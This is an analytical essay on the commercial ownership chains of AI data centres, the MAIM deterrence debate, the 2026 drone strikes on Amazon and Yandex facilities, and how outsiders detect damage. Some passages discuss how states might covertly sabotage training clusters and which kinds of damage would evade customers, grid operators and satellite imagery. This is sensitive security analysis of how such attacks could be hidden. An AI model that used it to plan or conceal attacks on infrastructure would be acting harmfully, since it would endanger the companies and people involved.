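# Commercial ownership of AI infrastructure and the difficulty of keeping attacks secret

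## Who owns AI data centres, and what an attacker would have to hide

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, full of chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. The field uses the term "frontier compute" for the biggest clusters of chips and the buildings that house them, which together run the most capable models. Strategists in several countries now think a rival might want to destroy frontier compute, and some have argued that states should be ready to do so.

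Most AI infrastructure is commercial property. A government can decide by itself whether to disclose damage to its own nuclear sites. But after an attack on a commercial data centre, several companies may know about the damage before any government does, and each has its own customers, creditors and staff to answer to. A state's ability to keep such an attack secret therefore depends a good deal on who owns each part of the data centre.

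### The chain of companies around one cluster

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. All five are publicly traded. Chinese AI computing power is also at least nominally owned by companies. The "Chinese" category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips that the group infers went to companies based in China, and does not imply that the Chinese government owns them.

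The companies that build AI models often don't own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using computing power equal to roughly 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as the common unit, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI's main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, while Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google. Microsoft also rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and passes it on to its own customers, so there can be two contracts between a model developer and the machines it uses. Competitors also rent from each other. SpaceX, which has its own AI business, leases capacity to Anthropic and Google.

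A campus at Abilene, Texas, shows most of the chain in one place. It is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion building programme involving OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), OpenAI's models run on the site, Oracle owns the hardware, and an infrastructure company called Crusoe built the campus. Eight buildings are planned, each with about 50,000 Nvidia chips. Electricity comes from on-site gas generation and the public grid. Microsoft has since partnered with Crusoe on the plot next door. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, updated on 23 November 2026, lists dozens of such sites and ranks Abilene second in the world by computing power, at about a million H100-equivalents.

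The companies involved differ from site to site. At two of the seven Stargate locations, SoftBank rather than Oracle will own the hardware. In Shackelford County, near Abilene, the landlord is Vantage Data Centers. Baxtel, an industry directory, lists the first building there as a lease and notes that OpenAI does not own it. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy will supply all the power.

Outside investors may own part of a data centre through a joint venture or a company set up for the purpose, and even a cluster that one technology firm owns outright may be collateral for that firm's debts, as Epoch AI points out. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana will be jointly owned in this way. TensorFeed, an online tracker of data centre projects, lists the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and the utility Entergy as Meta's partners.

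If something destroyed two of the eight buildings at Abilene, OpenAI would find out within seconds because its jobs would stop. Oracle's engineers would lose contact with about 100,000 chips, and Oracle would lose both the equipment and the rent. Crusoe, if it still runs the campus, would have staff on site. Electricity demand would fall by about 300 megawatts, going by the site's planned capacity, and whoever runs the gas plant or the grid could not miss that. Nvidia would learn of it when someone urgently ordered 100,000 replacement chips. A lender with a claim on the hardware would want to know whether it still existed. All six would know that something had happened, but only two or three would be able to inspect the wreckage.

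Fewer of these companies would notice subtler damage. If an intruder corrupted a training run so that months of computing produced a disappointing model, the chips would stay busy, the power would keep flowing and Oracle would still collect its rent. Only OpenAI would be in a position to notice, and its researchers might well blame themselves. Some intruders have the necessary skill. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years without detection. The long chain of companies therefore makes an attack hard to hide mainly when the damage is physical or large enough to stop the machines.

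A company that discovers an attack may also decide not to tell the government, based on its own judgement of who was responsible. IAPS reports that OpenAI discovered a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government.

### Fact, cause and author

An attacker who wants to keep an attack secret may want to hide the fact (that damage occurred), the cause (that somebody did it deliberately) or the author (who did it). Much of the confusion in this subject comes from failing to distinguish these three aims.

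Suppose a fire guts one hall of a data centre overnight. By morning, firefighters, staff and every customer whose service failed know about the fire, but nobody knows what caused it. Batteries and electrical gear also catch fire by accident, which helps a saboteur hide an attack. A week later, investigators find petrol residue in two separate places and conclude that the fire was arson, but they still don't know who was behind it. It might be a former employee, an extortionist or somebody who hates data centres. The last is believable, since the town of Lordstown, Ohio, has banned new data centres. Nobody learns that a state was responsible until months later, when the police arrest a man who took money from a stranger and an intelligence agency traces the money to a foreign government.

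Even if the first of these secrets came out on the night of the fire, a government could keep the third for decades, and for many purposes the third is the one it cares about.

An attack is covert if the attacker intends to stay unidentified or unacknowledged, whether or not anyone sees the damage. The arson above is covert even if the fire is shown on television. An attack is overt if the attacker acknowledges it or makes no effort to hide it. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres in March 2026 were overt. According to The Intercept (2026), they were the first deliberate attack on private data centres in military history. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* found it unclear whether the drone that damaged a site in Bahrain was aimed at the site and narrowly missed, or was aimed at something else. The three secrets therefore need not come out in order, since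 Iran was known to be the attacker even though its intention towards the Bahrain site was unclear.

Attribution is a judgement about who carried out an attack, and it can be private or public. An intelligence service may be confident it knows who was responsible while its government says nothing. Forced disclosure is publication that neither government chose, because a law or a contract required it or because outsiders saw what happened.

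The number of companies in the chain matters because each one is another route to forced disclosure. A little arithmetic gives a feel for it. Call the chance that a given secret becomes public within a stated time its exposure probability. If *n* companies know the secret, and each independently has a chance *p* of letting it out within, say, a month, then

exposure probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

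If six companies each have a 10% chance of revealing a secret, the chance that at least one does is about 47%. With twelve companies it is about 72%. The 10% is invented, and assuming independence is generous, because the companies may have signed the same confidentiality agreements and one government order might silence them all. The formula is still useful for showing that the three secrets have different exposure probabilities. Six companies may know the fact of the incident, and perhaps two know the cause once their engineers have looked at the debris. Quite possibly none ever learns who the author is, in which case the commercial chain does not directly raise the risk of the author being named. It can still raise that risk indirectly, because an investigation into the author usually starts with somebody announcing that there was an attack.

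### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument for attacking frontier compute is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. Under MAIM, states hold back from aggressive bids for sole dominance through AI because they expect rivals to sabotage such projects before they succeed. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. A later defence of the idea, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, relies partly on the difficulty of putting data centres underground, since they are so big and give off so much heat.

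Their proposal has an escalation ladder, a series of steps from mild to severe. The first is espionage to find out what the rival is building. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training process. If that is too weak, the attacker moves to overt cyberattacks that visibly disrupt targets such as cooling systems or nearby power plants. Above that are kinetic strikes, meaning physical attacks with weapons such as bombs and missiles.

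Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* offers a different escalation ladder. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system that outdoes humans in every strategically important field.) Cyberattacks are at the bottom. One rung up is unattributed physical sabotage. For example, China might secretly hire American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or even blow up a data centre. Above that come assassinations of researchers, then missiles, then nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors sort the lower rungs largely by how visible the attack is, whereas Delaney sorts by violence. On his ladder, an explosion can be less escalatory than a missile because nobody can say who caused it. The public would know about the explosion, and probably that it was sabotage, so the whole value of the operation lies in hiding who was responsible.

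Delaney gives his argument a probability of roughly 25%. It depends on three claims: that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (about 70%), that China would then attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months (about 60%), and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%). Each estimate assumes the earlier claims are true. His reasons for doubting the second claim include China's fear of escalation and the lack of a clear threshold for attacking. He also notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while physical strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current practice.

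He treats the United States and China as unified actors, while admitting that in America many private companies make the important decisions. He thinks this simplification is reasonable because Washington would probably take a more active role once attacks began. Perhaps it would, but the simplification matters a great deal for secrecy. No government can assume that OpenAI, Oracle, Crusoe, a utility and several creditors will all choose to stay silent, as a unified actor could.

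The lower rungs of MAIM are attractive because of a claim by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that some cyberattacks would leave few signs of an attack and bring "minimal diplomatic fallout". If they are right, a state could slow a dangerous rival at little risk of war. The claim is most plausible for the quiet corruption of a training run, which only the developer might notice, and becomes less plausible as the effect grows. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, and in 2025 roughly half of its capacity went to research and training. If the same split held, ruining six months of that work, enough to reach Delaney's threshold for delay, would waste about $12 billion of computing. A loss that size would be hard to keep inside one company, even if its origin stayed obscure.

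A second, non-financial difficulty is that deterrence requires the other side to know that it is being punished, and for what. Delaney suggests that a state escalating slowly could show its rival where its limits are, but a failure that passes for bad luck would not show this. The attacker therefore wants the rival government to know who was responsible without the rival's public finding out, which forced disclosure could prevent.

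Keeping an attack secret may make it easier for both sides to avoid escalation. If the public does not know about the attack, the government that suffered it can decide privately how to respond, or whether to respond at all. Once voters and legislators know that a foreign state burned down an American data centre, doing nothing looks like weakness, especially if the government has publicly promised to retaliate.

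By 2026 people in Washington were openly discussing military strikes on Chinese data centres. On 27 August the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank there, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama. Its summary urges American officials to run a scenario exercise on when and how the US might intervene against a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The options Stokes considered went as far as these strikes, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*.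 He thought sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

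## The strikes on Amazon and Yandex data centres in 2026

Between March and October 2026, military strikes damaged commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia. Each time, companies had to explain to paying customers why their services had stopped, sometimes while the building was still burning. Amazon and the Russian technology company Yandex left the most detailed record. Both posted customer notices within hours and changed the wording as more information came out.

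### Amazon in the Gulf, 1 to 4 March

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and several countries allied with the United States. Emirati forces counted two cruise missiles, 165 ballistic missiles and more than 540 drones fired at the UAE, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

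Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each region into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that a fault in one zone should not stop the others. Amazon reported on its health dashboard, a public page that tells customers about faults, that "objects" had hit a data centre in one of the three UAE zones at about 4:30 p.m. Dubai time on Sunday 1 March, causing "sparks and fire". The fire department had cut the power, including the backup generators, and Amazon was waiting for permission to turn it back on. It expected restoring connectivity to take several hours.

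Customers could tell from the word "objects" that something had hit the building from outside, which ruled out most ordinary accidents, but they could not tell whether anyone had aimed at it. Stray weapons were hitting Gulf cities that weekend, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon confirms its UAE data centers were ‘directly struck’ by Iranian drones*, so debris from an intercepted missile would have fitted the description as well as a drone would. When 404 Media asked about the outage, Amazon did not confirm an Iranian attack and referred the reporters to the dashboard. Amazon at first attributed the outage to connectivity and power problems, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*.

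By 9:22 a.m. New York time on Monday, the damage had spread. Amazon now expected recovery to take at least a day, because it had to repair buildings, cooling and power systems. It advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other regions, ideally in Europe.

Late that Monday, Amazon wrote that drones had "directly struck" two of its UAE sites and that another had come down near a third site, in Bahrain. This was the first time it had said so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), timestamped 4:21 a.m. UTC on Tuesday 3 March. Amazon listed structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires. About 60 services were down or impaired.

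Customers might have noticed much less if the drones had hit only one building. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) cites Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that Amazon has generally arranged its services so that losing a single data centre matters little. Others in the same zone take over, usually without any visible interruption. Losing several at once is more serious, since the remaining machines may not be able to carry all the work, and in the UAE the drones hit two of the three zones. Chan also notes that Amazon does not usually disclose exactly how many data centres it has. A cloud company could therefore lose one ordinary building without most of its customers finding out, although people nearby would know. The loss of a large training cluster would be harder to cover, because tens of thousands of chips work on one job and there is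 seldom a second cluster standing idle.

The size of an outage is also a poor guide to how violent its cause was. The drone strikes caused only local disruption, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world.

Amazon attributed the strikes to "the ongoing conflict in the Middle East", and the passages quoted in the press did not name Iran. Journalists added the name, and nobody had reason to doubt them. On 4 March Iranian state media reported that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site. A country at war has a motive to present a near miss as a hit, so the report does not establish what the Bahrain drone was aimed at.

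### Kyiv in September

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centres on 23 September 2026. The attack that day cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to Ukrainian officials. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russia damaged at least six facilities late that month, including ones belonging to MiroHost, Parkovy, Data Group, Utels and Pautina. Some had to shut down completely. Russia also hit infrastructure of two of Ukraine's main telecommunications companies, Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. By 8 October it had attacked at least eight companies, some more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026).

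The companies had no secret to reveal, because the Russian Defence Ministry publicly defended the strikes, saying that the data centres processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces. The laws of war protect civilian property unless it serves a military purpose, so the ministry needed a justification of this kind and had to make it public for it to be of any use.

Ukrainian officials responded by moving equipment underground, transferring data to the cloud and relocating some infrastructure abroad. An internet provider can do this with a few rooms of servers, but it would be far harder for a campus like Abilene.

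### Yandex, 8 to 11 October

Yandex is one of Russia's largest internet and cloud companies. It trains its own AI models, and its shares trade on the Moscow Exchange. Drones hit three of its five data centres between 8 and 11 October.

The first strike hit a data centre at Sasovo, a town in the Ryazan region, in the early hours of Thursday 8 October. The data centre held Lyapunov and Chervonenkis, two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train neural networks. Chervonenkis is the company's most powerful machine and ranked 19th in the world in 2021, but it later fell into the second hundred because sanctions made it difficult to upgrade. The data centre occupies part of the former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that works with defence companies and is under Western sanctions. Its location was not secret, as staff had shown off the equipment in September and said where they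 worked.

Yandex gave two accounts of that night. On the Telegram channel where Yandex Cloud posts customer alerts, the company acknowledged a power outage at one facility. It said it had moved work to other sites, warned that customers might have trouble creating new resources and advised them to move their own workloads elsewhere. It did not mention drones there, but its press office told journalists that drones had attacked the data centre, that there had been a fire and that the site had stopped working entirely. Kommersant's *Акции «Яндекса» снижались на 3% после атаки на его дата-центр в Сасово* (2026), published at 10:47 that morning, reports both accounts.

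The two accounts are consistent, since the attack presumably caused the power loss. Cloud customers mainly need to know which zone has failed and what to do about it, and the Telegram notice covered that. But it left out the attack, so somebody who read only the notice would have taken the incident for an ordinary electrical fault.

Governor Pavel Malkov was more guarded than the press office. He wrote that the roof of a company in the Sasovo district had caught fire, but did not name the company. The Defence Ministry said it had intercepted 399 drones overnight over 18 regions and Crimea. Neither mentioned a data centre. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) cited other evidence that morning, including a fire at Sasovo in NASA's satellite data and more than 1,300 complaints on Downdetector, which collects reports of outages. NetBlocks,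 a group that monitors the internet, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70% of its normal level. Eyewitnesses posted pictures of the burning plant. Other websites also failed, including the property site Cian and those of Russian Railways and several regional governments.

The governor's vague wording kept nothing secret, but the evidence that Yandex, a private company, revealed what the state wanted to hide is weak, because Russian state media carried the company's statement. The government may have had no objection, or may have decided that silence was pointless once so many websites had gone down.

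On Friday 9 October drones hit a second site, in the city of Kaluga, and Yandex announced the strike the same morning. In a statement quoted in Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026), the company said that several modules of the data centre were completely out of action and that it could not yet say how bad the damage was or when the equipment would work again. Governor Vladislav Shapsha said that drones had struck the city and injured nine people, but again did not say which facilities they had hit.

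The third strike came early on Sunday 11 October in Vladimir, where Yandex has its remaining supercomputer, Galushkin. At about 4 a.m. the company reported a large failure and disrupted power, according to h.ua's *У ніч на 11 жовтня безпілотники атакували дата-центр «Яндекса» у Володимирі* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of press coverage. The voice assistant Alice, Yandex's music service and more than 80 cloud services stopped, including the one through which other companies use Yandex's language model. Governor Aleksandr Avdeev confirmed that drones had attacked infrastructure at the edge of the city, and that two substations were off and about 5,000 residents had no electricity.

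This time Yandex Cloud itself disclosed the drone attack, announcing by 8:08 a.m. that the damage had shut the site down completely, according to *«Яндекс» сообщил о повреждении инфраструктуры дата-центра во Владимире* (2026) by the state broadcaster RT. Reuters' *Russia’s Yandex says data centre in Vladimir area shut down* (2026) carried the news abroad the same day, adding that nobody was hurt. The franker wording may have had a commercial reason. According to h.ua, Yandex had added drone attacks to its list of force majeure events, which are events beyond a company's control that can excuse it from its contracts. To use that excuse, a company has to say that there was an attack. If it blames the electricity supply, customers may ask why it had no better backup.

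Ukraine made no official comment on the day of the Sasovo strike, but Meduza and The Moscow Times both attributed it to Ukraine that day and linked it to the Russian strikes on Kyiv two weeks earlier.

### What investors and customers learned about the losses

Investors reacted while Yandex was still saying it did not know the extent of the damage. Its shares were down 3.11%, at about 3,570 roubles, when Kommersant reported the Sasovo strike on Thursday morning. At 11:02 on Friday, after the Kaluga announcement, they were down a further 4.2%, at about 3,420 roubles, according to Kommersant's *Акции «Яндекса» упали на 4% после новостей об атаке БПЛА на дата-центр* (2026). Together the two falls took roughly 7% off the share price.

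Yandex gave shareholders their first formal account of the attacks on 29 October, in *Яндекс объявляет финансовые результаты за III квартал 2026 года* (2026). The company confirmed that drones had attacked several data centres and damaged part of its infrastructure. The third-quarter figures did not reflect the damage because the quarter had ended on 30 September. Yandex said that the main functions of all its services were working again and that it was still assessing the consequences. It also withdrew its forecasts for the year, saying that additional outside factors after the attacks made the rest of 2026 hard to predict.

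Those forecasts were for revenue growth of about 20% and adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) of 350 billion roubles, according to BFM.ru's *«Яндекс» отозвал опубликованные прогнозы по выручке после атак на свои дата-центры* (2026). Yandex had earned 250 billion of that in the first nine months, so it needed another 100 billion in the last quarter, compared with 88 billion in the third. Revenue had grown by only 16% over the nine months, so Yandex was already behind its revenue target before the first drone strike. The withdrawn forecast is therefore a poor measure of what the strikes cost. A company in that position might even have found the attacks a convenient reason to stop forecasting.

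Yandex planned no increase in capital spending for the year because it had already paid for spare capacity and equipment. However, Radio Svoboda's *Восстановление дата-центров "Яндекса" после атак займёт месяцы* reported that recovery would take months and that replacement equipment could take up to half a year to arrive.

On 11 November, Otkrytye Sistemy's *Yandex Cloud не сможет восстановить около 3% клиентских данных* (2026) reported that, by Yandex's count, 2.84% of all client data on Yandex Cloud was permanently lost. Yandex blamed the losses on critical damage to equipment and on customers who had made no backups on the platform. It said customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing, and it has since made backups automatic for new virtual machines.

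Yandex Disk, the file storage service, did better. Users could reach 99.55% of its data by 19 November, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026). They could reach 99.99% of their files by 2 December, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

### How long each secret lasted

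The damage at every site became public almost immediately. Amazon reported the fire on the day it started, and Yandex posted its first notice about the Vladimir data centre before dawn. Neither company had much choice, because customers could see that their systems had stopped and needed to know whether to move their work.

The cause took longer to become public, and the delay varied. In the UAE, Amazon's statement about drones came at most just under 40 hours after the first impact. At Sasovo and Kaluga, the Yandex press office named drones on the same morning. In Vladimir, the announcement of an attack came about four hours after the notice about the power supply. Amazon may have been slower because it could not inspect the buildings until the authorities let its staff back in, or because it did not want to be the first to declare that Iran had bombed an American company, and its public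 statements fit either explanation.

The attacker's identity was rarely in doubt, though the companies did little to establish it. Amazon referred to drones and a regional conflict. Yandex mentioned drones in its quarterly statement but did not name the country that sent them. Everyone else inferred who was responsible from the circumstances, since one side in an ongoing war was launching hundreds of drones a night and some had hit a data centre.

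The attackers' intended targets remained uncertain longer than other details of the strikes. The Bahrain drone is one example. At Sasovo, both Antoniuk and Meduza thought it unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit the data centre or the Sasta plant around it. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir made an accident much less likely, because stray drones would probably not hit three of one company's five data centres in four days. If Sasovo had been the only strike, its intended target might never have become clear.

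All of these were drone strikes in open wars, so their timings show only how quickly visible destruction becomes public when nobody is trying very hard to hide it. They can't be used to estimate how likely a covert operation is to be exposed. Finding more cases would not easily fix this, because a successful covert attack would have been recorded as an accident. The early notices suggest how that might happen. On 8 October Yandex Cloud told its customers about a power outage, and within hours the drones, the photographs and the press office had made the attack public. If a saboteur had caused a real power failure at Sasovo in peacetime, the company could have posted the same notice, and perhaps nothing would have led anyone to correct it.

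The companies were also far less open about their machines than about their services. Amazon described damage to buildings and power systems but did not say how many servers or AI chips were ruined, or whether any employees had been injured. Yandex did not report the condition of its Lyapunov and Chervonenkis supercomputers on the day of the Sasovo strike. In later public updates it gave the share of recovered files to two decimal places but did not say whether the supercomputers had survived. The condition of those machines matters most to a state that attacks to slow a rival's AI programme. Ukraine could learn from the newspapers that the data centres were burning without knowing whether Yandex had lost a week of training or most of its capacity to train.

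## What outside observers, employees and journalists reveal

Anyone who wanted to know the condition of Yandex's supercomputers had to look beyond the company's updates. Internet monitors, grid operators, satellite analysts and drivers with phones can observe a data centre without its owner's permission, but most of what they can detect is about the service or the building. Outsiders usually learn what state the chips are in, and why they stopped, only if an employee talks.

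### Outages, power readings and passers-by

The fastest outside evidence comes from customers. Downdetector compares the number of complaints about a service with the usual number for that time of day, and NetBlocks tests whether networks respond, so a large failure shows up on both within minutes. The operator's status page is more specific about which services have failed, but the company chooses the wording, as when Amazon referred to "objects" and Yandex to a power outage.

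An attack on a cluster that is training a model would set off none of these alarms, because the cluster has no outside customers and its chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the building. If a developer used the same campus for training and for customers and lost a third of its chips, it could move some of the others from research to the paying services, and the public might see no outage. The loss would show up months later as a delayed model, and such delays have many innocent causes.

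Grid operators would notice the loss of a large cluster within seconds, but the public might not hear of it for months. On 10 July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to backup power at once, removing roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for power grids, published a review in January 2025 that named none of the data centres. Operators could not tell from such a drop alone whether a faulty line or a saboteur caused it. Smaller losses are also harder to detect. Two of the buildings at Abilene draw 300 megawatts, around half a per cent of ordinary demand in Texas. If they went offline, the site's own gas plant would absorb part of the change, and the power that AI training draws already swings sharply as jobs start, pause and fail.

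Bystanders are better than any of these instruments at revealing the cause. A few seconds of video of a drone hitting a roof show both that there was damage and that somebody intended harm. Gulf governments detained dozens of residents and foreigners while trying to suppress pictures of Iranian drone attacks, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. American police would find it much harder to stop people filming from a public road. But a passer-by cannot film a software intrusion, or a fire that stays inside a windowless hall.

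### How Epoch AI studies data centres from above

Epoch AI has done the most detailed public work on observing AI data centres. Its *Methodology* describes how its analysts find a site, identify it and estimate how much computing it holds.

Outside observers usually start with a news report, a permit or a social media post that gives a rough location. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they also found Amazon and Microsoft ones nearby. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

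The cooling equipment also gives away the size. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, so the amount of cooling limits the amount of computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls the cooling infrastructure a key reason why outsiders can discover large sites, since the chillers are enormous and hard to hide. In images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less, analysts can count the fans on each unit. They look up how much heat such a unit typically removes and calculate

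IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that reaches the computing equipment, and overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document.

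These estimates are sometimes wrong. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Abilene, it had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building and settled on 147.

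An analyst could use the same method to assess the damage from an attack. If a new photograph showed that fire had destroyed a quarter of the chillers, the analyst could infer that the site can run at most about three quarters of its computers at full power, unless it had spare cooling. A collapsed roof would be visible even in the free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite, although their ten-metre pixels are too coarse for counting fans. Sentinel-2 passes over a given place every few days, and the American company Planet Labs photographs most of the world's land once a day. To get the sharpest pictures, somebody usually has to order a satellite to photograph the site, so they must already suspect that something has happened.

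Damage that leaves the roof and the chillers intact is harder to detect by satellite. An intruder who ruined thousands of chips by tampering with their power supply would leave the outside of the building unchanged. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, concluded that satellite images are better for tracking construction than operations. Once a data centre is finished, little changes on the outside except the number of parked cars. The study also says that new images are harder to get than old ones, and cites a more sceptical assessment by the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, their type or their power consumption from satellite images.

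A drop in heat might reveal such an attack, since an idle data centre gives off much less. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal video from drones to check whether a site is operating. This is difficult from orbit. The thermal camera on Landsat, the American government's main land-survey satellite, has pixels about 100 metres wide, so a data hall covers only a handful of them. The satellites that detected the fire at Sasovo have even coarser pixels, but they can detect fires because open flames are much hotter than their surroundings.

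Outside observers also miss many data centres. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing from the database. Amazon's standard data hall has no obvious external fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips.

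Even when a site is well documented, outsiders may not know who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a database entry updated in September, estimates that the site has computing power equal to 199,000 H100s and cost $9 billion, but lists Google DeepMind only as a speculative user. If the site burned down, the public could learn within days roughly how much the damage cost without learning which model the fire had delayed. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that data centres and chips are unreliable measures of AI progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. If so, a rival government could not reliably judge how far an attack had set back its target by counting the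 buildings destroyed.

Outside images are nonetheless useful for catching false statements. FAS reports that in April 2025 the Emirati firm Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete, while images from that month showed unfinished foundations. In the same month, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis data centre of the AI company xAI, which had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing turbines after residents complained. Photographs from a small aircraft would likewise be enough to expose a company that described a gutted data hall as a minor electrical fault.

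### What satellite companies withheld during the Iran war

Nearly all the sharp satellite images that journalists use come from a few companies, and in 2026 the American ones restricted access to them. Planet's clients normally receive its images almost immediately, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 6 March, a week after the war with Iran began, Planet imposed a 96-hour delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones, though not of Iran. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and included Iran. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold images of the region indefinitely because the United States government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, as Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The decision also covered images taken since 8 March. Planet said it would still release some images case by case.

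Planet's main American competitor, Vantor, also restricted access. According to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), Vantor denied that the government had asked it to and described the limits as its own policy for times of conflict.

The US government has had the legal power to order such restrictions since 1992. Every American operator of imaging satellites needs a licence that includes "shutter control", which lets the government forbid the release of images on national security grounds. CJR found that the government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. In 2026, companies restricted images at the government's request. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite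 Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), summarising an opinion piece in *The New York Times*, notes that the government is these companies' largest customer, which gives its requests considerable weight.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet began restoring access by early July, but in late November Militarnyi still described the restoration as partial. Europe restricted far less. On 26 May, American officials asked the European Union to delay images from its Copernicus satellites, and the EU agreed to hold them for 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). The Council of the EU's decision of 13 July (2026) covers Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 satellites, and only a specified part of the Gulf of Oman.

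The restrictions slowed journalists but did not keep the damage secret. In May *The Washington Post* reported that Iran had damaged or destroyed at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, far more than the government had acknowledged. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the journalists started from 128 satellite images that Iranian state-affiliated media had published to advertise the strikes, and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 images. They also compared the Iranian images with older ones from Planet. Chinese firms were soon selling images of the places that American companies had stopped covering.

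The delay still hindered outside verification. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works from public sources, told CJR that such verification matters most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while competing accounts are still unsettled. A two-week hold lasts several times longer than that. Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat told GIJN that the delay made his team less certain, and that it had to qualify its findings until it could see the site. A hold of this length might give a government two quiet weeks to decide how to respond to an attack.

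Planet's delay in releasing satellite images could not have kept the attack on Amazon secret, because Amazon had named drones as the cause three days before the first delay. A delay would have mattered more for a remote training cluster, because no customer would report its loss.

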